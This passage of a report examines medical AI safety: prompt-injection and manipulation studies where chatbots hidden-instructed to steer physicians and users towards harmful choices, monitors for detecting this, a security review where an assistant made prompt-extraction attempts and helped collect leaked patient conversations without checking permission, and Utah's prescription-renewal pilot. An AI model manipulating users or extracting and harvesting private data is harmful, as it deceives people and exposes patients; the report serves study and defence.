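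That is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show what happens when somebody interferes. Developers have worked on resistance to prompt injection since 2025, so 94.4% is a poor estimate for today's models. But GPT-5 failed every time in a test only a year ago, so it would be rash to assume that the problem has gone away. A hospital choosing a model could repeat the five-run test on it in an afternoon.

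### Would this happen in a clinic?

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tried to make medical models err. They judged that 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in ordinary clinical work, 19 did not, and three partly did. In 15 of the 19, the problem was "intentional misrepresentation", where the test's author tried to deceive the model. An earlier version of Lee's study is one of these.

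This criticism matters little for a security test. The reviewers asked whether a practising clinician might plausibly put such a question to a model, and an attacker isn't a clinician seeking help. Chang and colleagues themselves call stress tests essential for finding technical failures, but argue that the results don't predict how a system will behave in routine use. The 94.4% is the share of attempted attacks that succeeded. A patient's risk also depends on how often people attempt such attacks, which this kind of experiment can't measure.

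Lee's test was more realistic than most in that it included follow-up questions, which real patients ask. Nearly all the studies in the review gave the model a single prompt. The fall from 94.4% to 69.4% between turns 4 and 6 suggests that a question about safety sometimes undoes the manipulation, so single-prompt tests may make manipulation look more lasting than it is.

### A one-line warning

False information can also reach a chatbot by accident, for example when a patient misremembers the name of a diagnosis. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, wrote fictional cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to six models, first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. There were 300 cases, according to Medical Economics (2025).

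Without the caution, the models often explained the invented term as if it were real. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* reports that this happened in 50% to 82% of cases, while Medical Economics puts the maximum at 83%. The caution cut these errors nearly in half, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Chang's team also classified this test as implausible, since real patients don't deliberately invent diseases. But a model that expands on an invented disease may well do the same with a misspelled one. In a later study of nine models, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, models also repeated false claims that researchers had put in realistic hospital notes.

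In September 2026, a team led from Mount Sinai published a much larger test of reminders. The team gave 20 open models instructions that conflicted with a patient's safety, such as skipping recommended blood tests to reduce workload. Some instructions were marked as urgent or came from a supervisor. The model chose one of four actions, which included obeying, keeping to the recommended care and asking a clinician. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that short reminders cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and that 19 of the 20 models improved. In about a fifth of the groups of ten identical requests, the model didn't give the same kind of answer every time, so a single safe answer is weak evidence that a model will respond safely to the same request again.

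A deployer can quickly add such a reminder to its system prompt, and probably should. It will work less well against a deliberate attack, because it is in the same stream of text as the attacker's instructions and the attacker can write something to counter it. When Clusmann and colleagues instructed their models to behave ethically, the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64.8% to 27.8%, but the other three models didn't clearly improve. Using a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer didn't help those three either, presumably because the copy received the same hidden instruction.

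The Mount Sinai researchers don't claim that a reminder can replace clinical oversight, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*. They recommend automated safety tests before a hospital starts using a model and after every update. Clusmann and colleagues also wanted people to double-check highly critical decisions.

### Whether physicians notice

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint from October, tested how well physicians resist a chatbot that steers them towards harmful decisions. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injuries and similar emergencies. The physicians used a chatbot to help them make a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised cases. They didn't know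 that it had been instructed to steer them towards the correct option in one condition and a harmful option in the other. Every physician experienced both conditions, and a panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Chatbot steering towards correct options | Chatbot steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
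| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile chatbot, 141 reported nothing unusual about the chatbot. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

The experiment covered 2,485 decisions, or about 11 per physician across both conditions. If the hostile chatbot had been equally likely to mislead every physician on every decision, only about six of the 225 would have made no harmful decisions, but 35 made none. Some physicians or cases seem to have been harder to steer than others. It would be very useful to know why, since experience doesn't appear to explain it.

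Physicians might do somewhat better in a hospital than in the study, because a real patient would be at risk and they could examine the patient and talk to colleagues. The study compared the manipulated chatbot with one that pushed the right answer, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. Some of the fall in correct decisions, from 83% to 25%, may come from losing good help and not from the manipulation. The loss of good help can't explain the rise in harmful decisions, unless unaided physicians in their own field choose a harmful option far more often than 2% of the time. The study is new, and other researchers haven't yet reviewed or repeated it.

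Other research is more favourable about experienced physicians. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, a researcher named Xu says that experienced primary care physicians coped much better than others when an AI made mistakes, because they could check its explanation against what they already knew. The two findings are compatible because an ordinary mistake comes with whatever explanation the model happens to produce, whereas a steering model can choose the harmful option that is easiest to justify and defend it with a new argument when the physician objects. The Columbia researchers also found that clinicians deferred to the AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, a weakness that applies in both situations.

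### Noticing and resisting

If people don't notice manipulation, a monitor could point it out. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 people in the United States, who used a chatbot for everyday tasks instead of medical ones, planning a trip to Paris and researching a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies, for instance by flattering them or by describing one hotel warmly and the other in a single flat sentence. Participants could flag any reply that looked manipulative.

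Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative reply. The team split the participants into five groups of 30. One group got no help, and two read an explanation of the tricks beforehand. In the other two, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked whenever a classifier detected manipulation, and the user saw a short prompt to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the prompt, and the other had to write a reply to it before continuing.

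| Help given | Manipulative replies flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Explanation beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Explanation and a writing exercise beforehand | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

People who could dismiss the warnings followed fewer of the manipulative suggestions than people without help, but they flagged hardly more replies and were no more aware of manipulation when asked afterwards. Half of the group without help chose the hotel that cost more and had worse ratings, compared with 13% of the group with dismissible warnings. Among the different kinds of manipulation, participants most often flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories and feelings (14% of the time), but they still went along with 73.3% of the suggestions that came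 with those claims.

This was the only form of help with a statistically significant effect on what people chose. With 30 people in each group, though, the study can't establish that it works better than an explanation given beforehand. The team had expected the compulsory written reply to work best, but it didn't. They cite a similar result from psychiatry, where three methods of making people stop and think did not reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations on judgements about the risk of violence.

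Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) got a stronger result with blunter warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw on-screen warnings that named each manipulative tactic, highlighted the words concerned and explained the chatbot's possible aim. These people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim, and they rated it as less reliable and less ethical. Here, recognising the manipulation and resisting it went together. Perhaps warnings help more when they explain the chatbot's aim as well as showing that something looks wrong. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because this study measured beliefs and Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured choices.

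False alarms would be a serious problem for either system in a hospital. In the group with dismissible warnings, the AI Watchdog classifier raised an alarm on about 8.7 of the 10 replies that the chatbot was instructed to make manipulative, and on 4.1 of the other 18. About two in three alarms were therefore right, but only because the researchers had made manipulation so common. If one reply in a thousand were manipulative, the same classifier would be right about once in 260 alarms, and physicians would soon learn to ignore it.

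### What a reviewing physician can add

Clinician review is a second way to detect harmful advice, and it is most valuable when the clinician's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 draft recommendations are harmful. A physician who decided each case without seeing the draft might make the same harmful choice in, say, five of those 100, and comparing the two decisions would expose the other 95. A physician who read the chatbot's argument first, and accepted it as often as the physicians in Barrit's experiment did, would accept 49 of the harmful recommendations.

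Ordinary errors should get through less often than 49% of the time, since that figure comes from a chatbot set up to mislead. Review is therefore probably a decent safeguard against ordinary errors but a poor one against manipulation. A hospital also can't count on its physicians to report a problem with the chatbot, because only two of the 225 suspected systematic steering.

Hospitals can track how often physicians overrule the chatbot, but a low rate may not mean that its advice is good. If somebody manipulated the chatbot and its arguments became more persuasive, physicians might overrule it no more often than before, even as the advice got worse.

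The simplest improvement is for the physician to record a decision before seeing the chatbot's recommendation. This loses most of the time the chatbot was meant to save, so a hospital might do it only for dangerous drugs and a random 5% of everything else. In the example above, that random sample would contain 500 cases. If 1% of recommendations are harmful and the physician disagrees with 95% of those, the chance of catching at least one harmful recommendation is about 99%. If an attack affects only 0.1% of recommendations, the chance falls to about 38%, so the hospital would need a larger sample or to sample for longer.

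A hospital can also measure how well its reviewers catch harmful recommendations by planting some among the real ones, while ensuring that the planted ones never reach a patient. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using pictures of weapons. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted cases, the hospital can estimate their recall at roughly 50% to 70%. The planted cases need convincing explanations, because a reviewer who spots a crude error may still accept a well-argued one.

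Fixed rules are more dependable than any of these measures for dangers that doctors already know about. Like the kettle shop's refund check, software that compares a prescription with the hospital's own records of the patient's pregnancy and other medicines doesn't depend on the conversation. Physicians would have more time for decisions that no rule covers, such as whether a headache needs an opioid, though these are the decisions where a persuasive chatbot could most easily mislead them.

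## A security review of a medical chatbot for patients

The experiments on medical advice tested how models and physicians respond to manipulation, not whether the software around a chatbot is secure. In a May preprint, *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) describe a public chatbot that answered patients' questions about a disease. With little more than a web browser, they could read its instructions, its source documents and up to 1,000 of its most recent conversations.

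The review doesn't name the chatbot, its deployer or the disease. The chatbot was a RAG system built on a widely used open-source framework, and it answered from eight documents, including patient-education material and scientific articles.

### Exploring with an assistant, confirming by hand

In the first stage, the two researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 through a consumer subscription. They connected it to a browser, told it they had built the chatbot, and asked it to help them check for leaks. Claude made eight different attempts, some direct and some disguised, to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. It then looked for other information the application might be exposing and suggested what to check next.

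The researchers treated the results of this stage only as leads. In the second stage, they opened the chatbot in Chrome, typed a test question and used the browser's built-in developer tools to see what the page sent and received. They counted a finding only if they could reproduce it by hand. This rule excluded anything the assistant had invented, but it couldn't reveal faults that nobody had thought to look for.

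They write that the review needed no specialist skills, which slightly understates the skill involved. To confirm some findings, they sent the server their own requests, using details that the page had exposed. Few patients would know how to do this, but a web developer would, and an AI assistant can explain it to anyone else.

### What the application gave away

The chatbot generally deflected direct requests for its system prompt. However, every time a visitor asked a question, the prompt passed through the visitor's browser, along with the settings for the model and the document search. These settings listed seven language models, one in use and six on standby, and the internal address of the database that held the documents. The field for the database's access key was empty. The server also gave out a technical description of 25 addresses where it accepted requests.

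The document store was open too. Anyone could get every passage and its position in the original document, then put the passages in order to recover the full text of all eight documents.

The most serious problem was the exposure of patients' conversations. Without logging in, a visitor could get the 1,000 most recent records, each with a patient's question, the reply, the time and a keyword. The records went back several months and included questions in several languages. A feature that suggested questions as a visitor typed caused a smaller leak by sending earlier users' questions to the visitor's browser.

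According to its published description, the system stored no personal information or chat histories, and its system prompt was designed for patients and validated by AI specialists. The prompt that Madrid-García and Rujas found was short and generic, with none of the safety instructions that the description implied.

The records didn't include names or other direct identifiers, but free text can still be revealing. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found personal health data in 21.31% of them and rated 3.62% as a high-to-extreme privacy risk, because of details such as stigmatised conditions or precise locations. People use ChatGPT for many purposes, so the share with health data is probably much higher for a chatbot about one disease. A neighbour may easily recognise a patient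 who mentions a rare symptom, a pregnancy and a small town.

Madrid-García and Rujas reported the faults confidentially in April 2026, and the application then went offline for repairs.

### The wrong side of the trust boundary

A trust boundary is the line between the parts of a system that the deployer controls and the parts that it doesn't. The deployer controls the server but not the visitor's browser. Visitors can read everything the server sends to their browser, even if the page never displays it, and can change anything the browser sends back. Madrid-García and Rujas conclude that the application's main weakness was a misplaced trust boundary. The application treated the browser as part of the deployer's own system.

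Eurostar's chatbot had the same weakness in reverse, because its server accepted old messages that a visitor could have altered. The medical chatbot may have had this weakness too, since the browser sent the system prompt with each question. If the server used that copy, a visitor could have rewritten the chatbot's instructions for their own conversation. The researchers don't report trying this, which would have gone beyond a read-only review.

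The mistake may have started with a prototype. A programmer trying out a new chatbot is also its user, so it is convenient to have the settings and stored conversations available in the browser. If the deployer then puts the same software on the public internet, every visitor gets the programmer's access. Madrid-García and Rujas warn about demonstration defaults like these, and add that AI tools now let people with little knowledge of security build such chatbots.

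Testing only the chatbot's answers would have missed these faults. If a tester sent 1,000 manipulative questions and the chatbot refused every one, the tester would report a perfect score, even though the system prompt had passed through the browser 1,000 times. The test also wouldn't show whether the stored conversations were secure, because the model doesn't control access to them. Most evaluations of medical models would have missed these faults too. Madrid-García and Rujas cite an analysis which found that about 95% of such evaluations focused on accuracy.

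The leaked system prompt probably mattered least, and by OWASP's guidance the deployer's main failure was leaving the conversations open. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises deployers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, since attackers can work out many of its rules from the chatbot's behaviour. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list broadens the risk to "hidden context exposure". According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, developers should assume that outsiders could discover any such text and should keep passwords out of it.

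Leaks like this one are also better documented than prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP found specialists' fears about the disclosure of sensitive information closely matched the record of real incidents, which was not the case for prompt injection.

### Eight minimum expectations

Madrid-García and Rujas propose eight minimum expectations for medical RAG chatbots. The table applies each one to their findings.

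| Expectation | What a reviewer checks | What it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Whether instructions, settings or keys reach the browser | Exposure of the system prompt and settings |
| Access control | Whether the server refuses internal requests from people who haven't logged in | Public access to documents and conversations |
| Data stewardship | What the server stores, for how long, and what patients are told | Undisclosed storage of conversations |
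| Knowledge-base governance | Which documents are live and whether they contain private material | Exposure of any sensitive documents |
| Response minimisation | Whether the browser receives more than the answer and its references | Leaks of raw passages and earlier users' questions |
| Monitoring and response | Whether unusual access raises an alarm and somebody acts on it | Reliance on outsiders to report the fault |
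| Independent audit | Whether outsiders tested the system before launch and have done so since | Launch with these faults in place |
| Dual-use readiness | Whether the testers used AI assistants, as an attacker might | Faults that only an AI-assisted attacker would find |

Access control would have prevented the most harm. If the deployer had only hidden the settings on the web page, anyone who found the right address could still have read the conversations. The server itself has to reject unauthorised requests, so a reviewer should try each of its functions as an anonymous visitor, as a patient and as an employee.

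To stop the suggested questions from leaking information, the deployer has to limit what the server sends, for example by taking the questions from a list that its staff wrote. A login wouldn't stop this leak, because the feature has to work for every visitor. A reviewer can find such leaks by comparing everything the browser receives with what the page displays.

Handling stored data carefully limits the damage when other protections fail. If a chatbot receives ten questions a day, 1,000 records cover 100 days, and deleting each record after 30 days would leave only 300 to steal. Madrid-García and Rujas also recommend encrypting stored data. Encryption protects patients if somebody steals a disk, but it wouldn't have helped here if the server decrypted the records for anyone who requested them.

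A reviewer can check a privacy notice by asking the chatbot a distinctive question and then searching the deployer's databases, logs and backups for it. Here, this search would have contradicted the claim that the system stored no chats. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a German study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, gives a more candid account. The team collected no names, but acknowledged that patients' words could identify them and that conversations were not automatically deleted during the study. A permanent service would also need to set a date for deleting conversations.

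Keeping no records is also a problem, because the deployer would struggle to investigate complaints about its chatbot. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice and was hospitalised with hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors couldn't see what the chatbot had told him. It is probably best to keep conversations for a short, stated period and let patients download their own.

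The eight exposed documents were mostly material that anyone may read, so their exposure probably did little harm. But another deployer might load clinical notes or doctors' internal opinions into the same kind of system. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends document stores that check each user's permissions. Without such checks, a deployer should include only documents that every user may read, because the chatbot may quote any of them.

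An independent auditor who uses AI assistants meets both of the last two expectations. The audit needs repeating because an update can accidentally reintroduce a vulnerability that an earlier repair fixed.

### Noticing an intruder

Monitoring matters most when access control fails, for example because an update has removed a login check. OWASP's *A09:2021*, part of its separate list of web application risks, describes a children's health plan that missed a breach of more than 3.5 million records until an outsider reported it. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025* records that the 2025 edition calls this category "Logging & Alerting Failures", and the mention of alerting is apt because logs help only if someone reads them.

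A reviewer first checks what the server logs. For each request, the log should record the time, the account or IP address, the function used and the number of records returned. It should leave out what patients wrote, or it will become a second store of health data to protect.

The reviewer then checks what triggers an alarm. An alarm for sudden bursts of traffic would have missed this review, because Madrid-García and Rujas never sent requests faster than an ordinary user would, and a single request could return 1,000 records. If the chatbot received ten questions a day, an intruder could collect every conversation by making one such request every three months, without visibly increasing traffic.

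Rate limits, which the researchers also recommend, have a similar weakness. If the server returned at most 20 records per request and accepted one request a minute from each visitor, a visitor could still copy 1,000 records in 50 minutes. The limits would work better against automated programs that try thousands of addresses or run up the deployer's bill for the model.

An alarm based on who requests which data is more reliable. No patient needs a list of other people's conversations, so if the server sends one to anyone outside the staff, something is wrong. This avoids most of the false alarms that a classifier would raise when looking for rare misuse among a million ordinary conversations. If two employees each export the conversations once a week, there are only 104 legitimate exports a year, and a colleague can check every one. Refused requests are a less reliable trigger, because automated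 programs constantly probe public websites.

The deployer can also plant an invented conversation among the real ones and have the server raise an alarm whenever it sends out text from that conversation. This could catch leaks through routes that nobody thought to watch, such as the suggested questions.

Monitoring the chatbot for strange messages can also help. The review began with several attempts to extract the system prompt, and an alarm for these might have alerted the deployer at that point. However, an intruder who goes straight to the browser's traffic can type an ordinary question, which would not set off this alarm. To test the alarms, a reviewer can, with the deployer's permission, request the planted conversation from an outside account and time how long somebody takes to respond.

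### After the alarm

NIST (2025) advises organisations to make responding to security incidents part of their everyday risk management. Its guidance covers six functions, which Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations* lists as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For a small medical chatbot, a plan for responding and recovering might fit on a page, but the deployer has to write it before an incident happens.

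The plan should name people who can switch the chatbot off at any hour. Switching off an information service is an easy decision, as long as patients can get the same leaflets elsewhere. Staff should then save a copy of the logs, because a repair or restart might erase them. They should next close the leak and replace every password and key it exposed, since an intruder's copies would otherwise still work.

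The deployer also has to find out who read the records. If the logs go back to the start of the fault and show that only two researchers requested the conversations, the deployer can tell patients that. If the server keeps logs for only two weeks but the fault lasted months, the deployer has to assume that strangers copied everything.

In 2025, researchers at Cybernews found an unsecured server carrying messages between patients and Unimed, a Brazilian healthcare cooperative, including chats with its chatbot Sara. TechRadar's *World’s largest healthcare cooperative leaks millions of patient-doctor messages* reports that the researchers intercepted more than 140,000 messages and that at least 14 million could have passed through the server. Some of the exposed data included names and phone numbers. Unimed secured the server and said it had so far found no evidence that sensitive data had leaked,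 but this offers little reassurance unless its logs could have shown such a leak.

Before the service reopens, an outsider should repeat the test that revealed the fault, and the deployer should run the same test after every later update. The plan also needs a working address where outsiders can report problems, since Eurostar lost the first report it received. The law determines whom the deployer must notify. Madrid-García and Rujas don't report whether anyone told the patients in their case, and because they didn't name the chatbot, patients can't tell from the paper whether it was the one they used.

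### Testing a live health service

The researchers contacted the deployer only after they had finished, so they tested a live health service without its permission. A good argument for doing this is that a prepared test copy might have had the correct settings, which would have hidden the gap between the published privacy claims and the real service. Patients were also at risk regardless of whether the researchers tested it.

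The reviewers changed nothing, didn't try to identify anyone, kept only the information they needed, and left sensitive text and technical details out of the paper. They also withheld the chatbot's name, which made their findings harder to misuse.

Their handling of the conversations is harder to defend. During the first stage, they asked the assistant to download past conversations and write a program to collect all the records. They could have proved the leak by asking the chatbot a question and finding that question in the exposed store, without reading anyone else's questions. They say they disclosed nothing to third parties, but don't make clear whether the assistant processed patients' text. If it did, that text probably went to Anthropic's servers.

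The assistant never refused a request, although the researchers had expected it to refuse or at least ask whether they had permission. They accept that this doesn't establish how the model behaves in general, since they observed only one assistant working on one chatbot for people who claimed to own it.

A blanket refusal would be a poor solution, because a small patient organisation testing its own chatbot would make the same first request. The later requests were more suspicious, because a real owner could read the stored conversations in their own database and would have little reason to collect them through a leak. An assistant could reasonably help somebody check whether a leak exists, then ask for proof of ownership before collecting any records. The owner could provide this by placing a code on the site, as website owners already do for other services. Even so, stricter assistants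 wouldn't have protected these patients from an intruder who knew how to use a browser's developer tools.

### How far one case goes

Madrid-García and Rujas reviewed only one chatbot, and their paper is a preprint. Others can't easily check the findings, because the researchers withheld the chatbot's name and the application went offline. The shutdown suggests the deployer took the faults seriously. The researchers warn against generalising to all RAG systems, but think the pattern is likely to occur elsewhere.

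Studies of other kinds of software offer some evidence for this. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) examined the code of 11 applications that connect language models to robots or similar machines, and found that 10 accepted commands that changed the system without a login. The sample is small, and some of the applications may never have run on the public internet. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) found security flaws, such as missing logins and missing encryption, in a large share of the healthcare services it could reach online. Those services exchange scans and medical records, so the figures don't apply directly to chatbots.

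A closer parallel is Chat & Ask AI, an app that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stores the conversations itself. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that an independent researcher said a badly configured database let him access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Some of the messages were about suicide, although the app isn't a medical one.

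None of these cases gives a failure rate for medical chatbots. Estimating one would require testing a random sample of these chatbots, preferably with their deployers' consent. However, deployers who suspect a problem might be the least likely to agree.

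## Utah's prescription-renewal chatbot

In Utah, a chatbot from the start-up Doctronic interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. The patient chatbot that leaked information, by contrast, only answered questions, so patients still needed a doctor to get medicine. A physician has been checking the Utah chatbot's decisions, but Doctronic and the state plan to drop most of the checks if it does well. They therefore have to decide how many good decisions are enough, and whether its record with honest patients helps predict how it will handle dishonest ones.

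Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescription renewals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for one company at a time, for up to a year, to gather evidence. In this case, the main goal is to stop patients running out of medicine. MedCity News (2026) cites research suggesting that up to half of people with heart disease or diabetes don't keep to their medication plan.

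### What the system may renew

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, a contract that both sides signed in October 2025. It lets the chatbot renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a drug or change a dose. It lists 192 permitted drugs, mostly common ones like statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers. The state has since removed two, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in a headache remedy.

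The system may not renew controlled substances, drugs such as opioids and amphetamines that the law restricts because people abuse them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is less strict than its wording suggests, because the permitted list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memo gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter.

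Suppose a man is running out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the list. He opens an account and proves his identity through an outside verification company, which also stops him from opening several accounts to collect extra refills. He photographs his pill bottle, and software reads the label and checks that the name is his. Doctronic then looks him up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.

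Otherwise, the chatbot asks him how well the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in his health. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal, which goes to his pharmacy marked as coming from an AI. If the case is complicated, the information conflicts or the drug may be harming him, the system must pass him to a physician. He can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can also refer the renewal to one. After a limited number of renewals, he has to see a clinician in person or by video.

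Like the kettle shop's server, this design takes the most important facts from records that the conversation can't change. The man can't get a drug that isn't on the list, whatever he tells the chatbot, and if he gives a false dose, it should conflict with the database. But most of the system's information about his current health comes from him.

The contract reduces physician review in three phases:

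| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5% to 10% each month |

### Still in phase one, as far as anyone has reported

In April 2026, the state confirmed that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In July, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that this was still true and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The state's October FAQ explains how a group of drugs can advance to phase two, but doesn't report that any has. Some reports nevertheless give the impression that the chatbot already works alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals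 "without physician involvement" in January 2026. The contract eventually permits this, but it hadn't happened yet.

Accounts of the 250 reviews also differ. The contract counts the first 250 patients in total, but Becker's already reported in January that the count was 250 prescriptions per drug class. The FAQ presents the count by group as a later change. Each medication group now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the state must then approve the move. The contract's first term runs from October 2025 to October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision.

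### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eight physicians and three physician assistants on the 14-member Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board learned of the pilot only after it went live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody has to consider whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right and whether a new medicine interacts with it. Without that review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

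The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was safe because a physician was reviewing every decision. This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address phase two, when a patient may have taken the drug before a physician looks at the case, or phase three, when a physician may never look at it.

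The May 6 memo gave more weight to the clinical argument. A dispensing record shows what the patient collected from a pharmacy, but a full medical record may also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. The memo acknowledged that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

Even so, the office recommended against requiring access to full records. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude the people who most need an easier way to renew. The office also noted that doctors often approve renewals with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation. The comparison with pharmacists is fairly weak, as the office partly conceded, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face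 to face and may know their history. The office preferred to have Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

The office also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, the system would have to ask fixed questions about bleeding, recent operations and interacting painkillers. A "yes" to any of them would send the case to a physician. This is a better safeguard than letting the chatbot decide which symptoms matter, because ordinary software can check the answers.

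The board and the office now work together more closely. The board has set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stayed out of the dispute. In January it declined to comment to Politico and described the matter as outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) by the Associated Press (AP). It had also not authorised any AI chatbot, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, which relayed the AP's reporting. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the AP whether they had asked for the FDA's permission, which some experts think federal law on medical devices requires.

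### Five months of results

The state has published results from the pilot's first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the referrals. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

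| System's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Thought the system was too cautious | 87 |

The 65 cases matter most, because without prior review those patients would have received the drug before anyone asked for the missing information. Many of them would probably have come to no harm, since the physician renews the same drug a few days later if a patient's blood test turns out normal. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state wrote that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that none of the reported disagreements rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic supplied the analyses of those disagreements.

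The 87 overcautious referrals take up physicians' time but are otherwise harmless, and the state welcomes this caution in a new system. It eventually wants fewer such referrals, but that would require changing the system, and the physicians' past agreement would then be weaker evidence about the new version.

These results are less favourable than the 99.2% that Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state. That figure is how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in a study of 500 urgent-care video appointments. Their main diagnoses matched in 81% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription, so the 91% is a better guide to the pilot.

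Even the 91% may be too high, because the physicians judged each case from the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a new medicine, the physician might approve the renewal without knowing that anything was missing. To measure this, Doctronic could have a clinician interview a random sample of patients again, without seeing the chatbot's notes, and compare the two decisions.

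### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one drug group and find none that would have harmed the patient. If the true rate of harmful renewals is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{250}$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{250}=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/250}\approx 0.012$$

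The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.2%, or about one renewal in 84. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

| Cases reviewed, none harmful | Highest plausible rate | Harmful renewals per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The second row matches the first two phases of the original contract combined. Whether 0.24% is acceptable depends on the harm. It might be acceptable if the harm is renewing an allergy tablet that the patient no longer needs, but not if it is a haemorrhage caused by a blood thinner.

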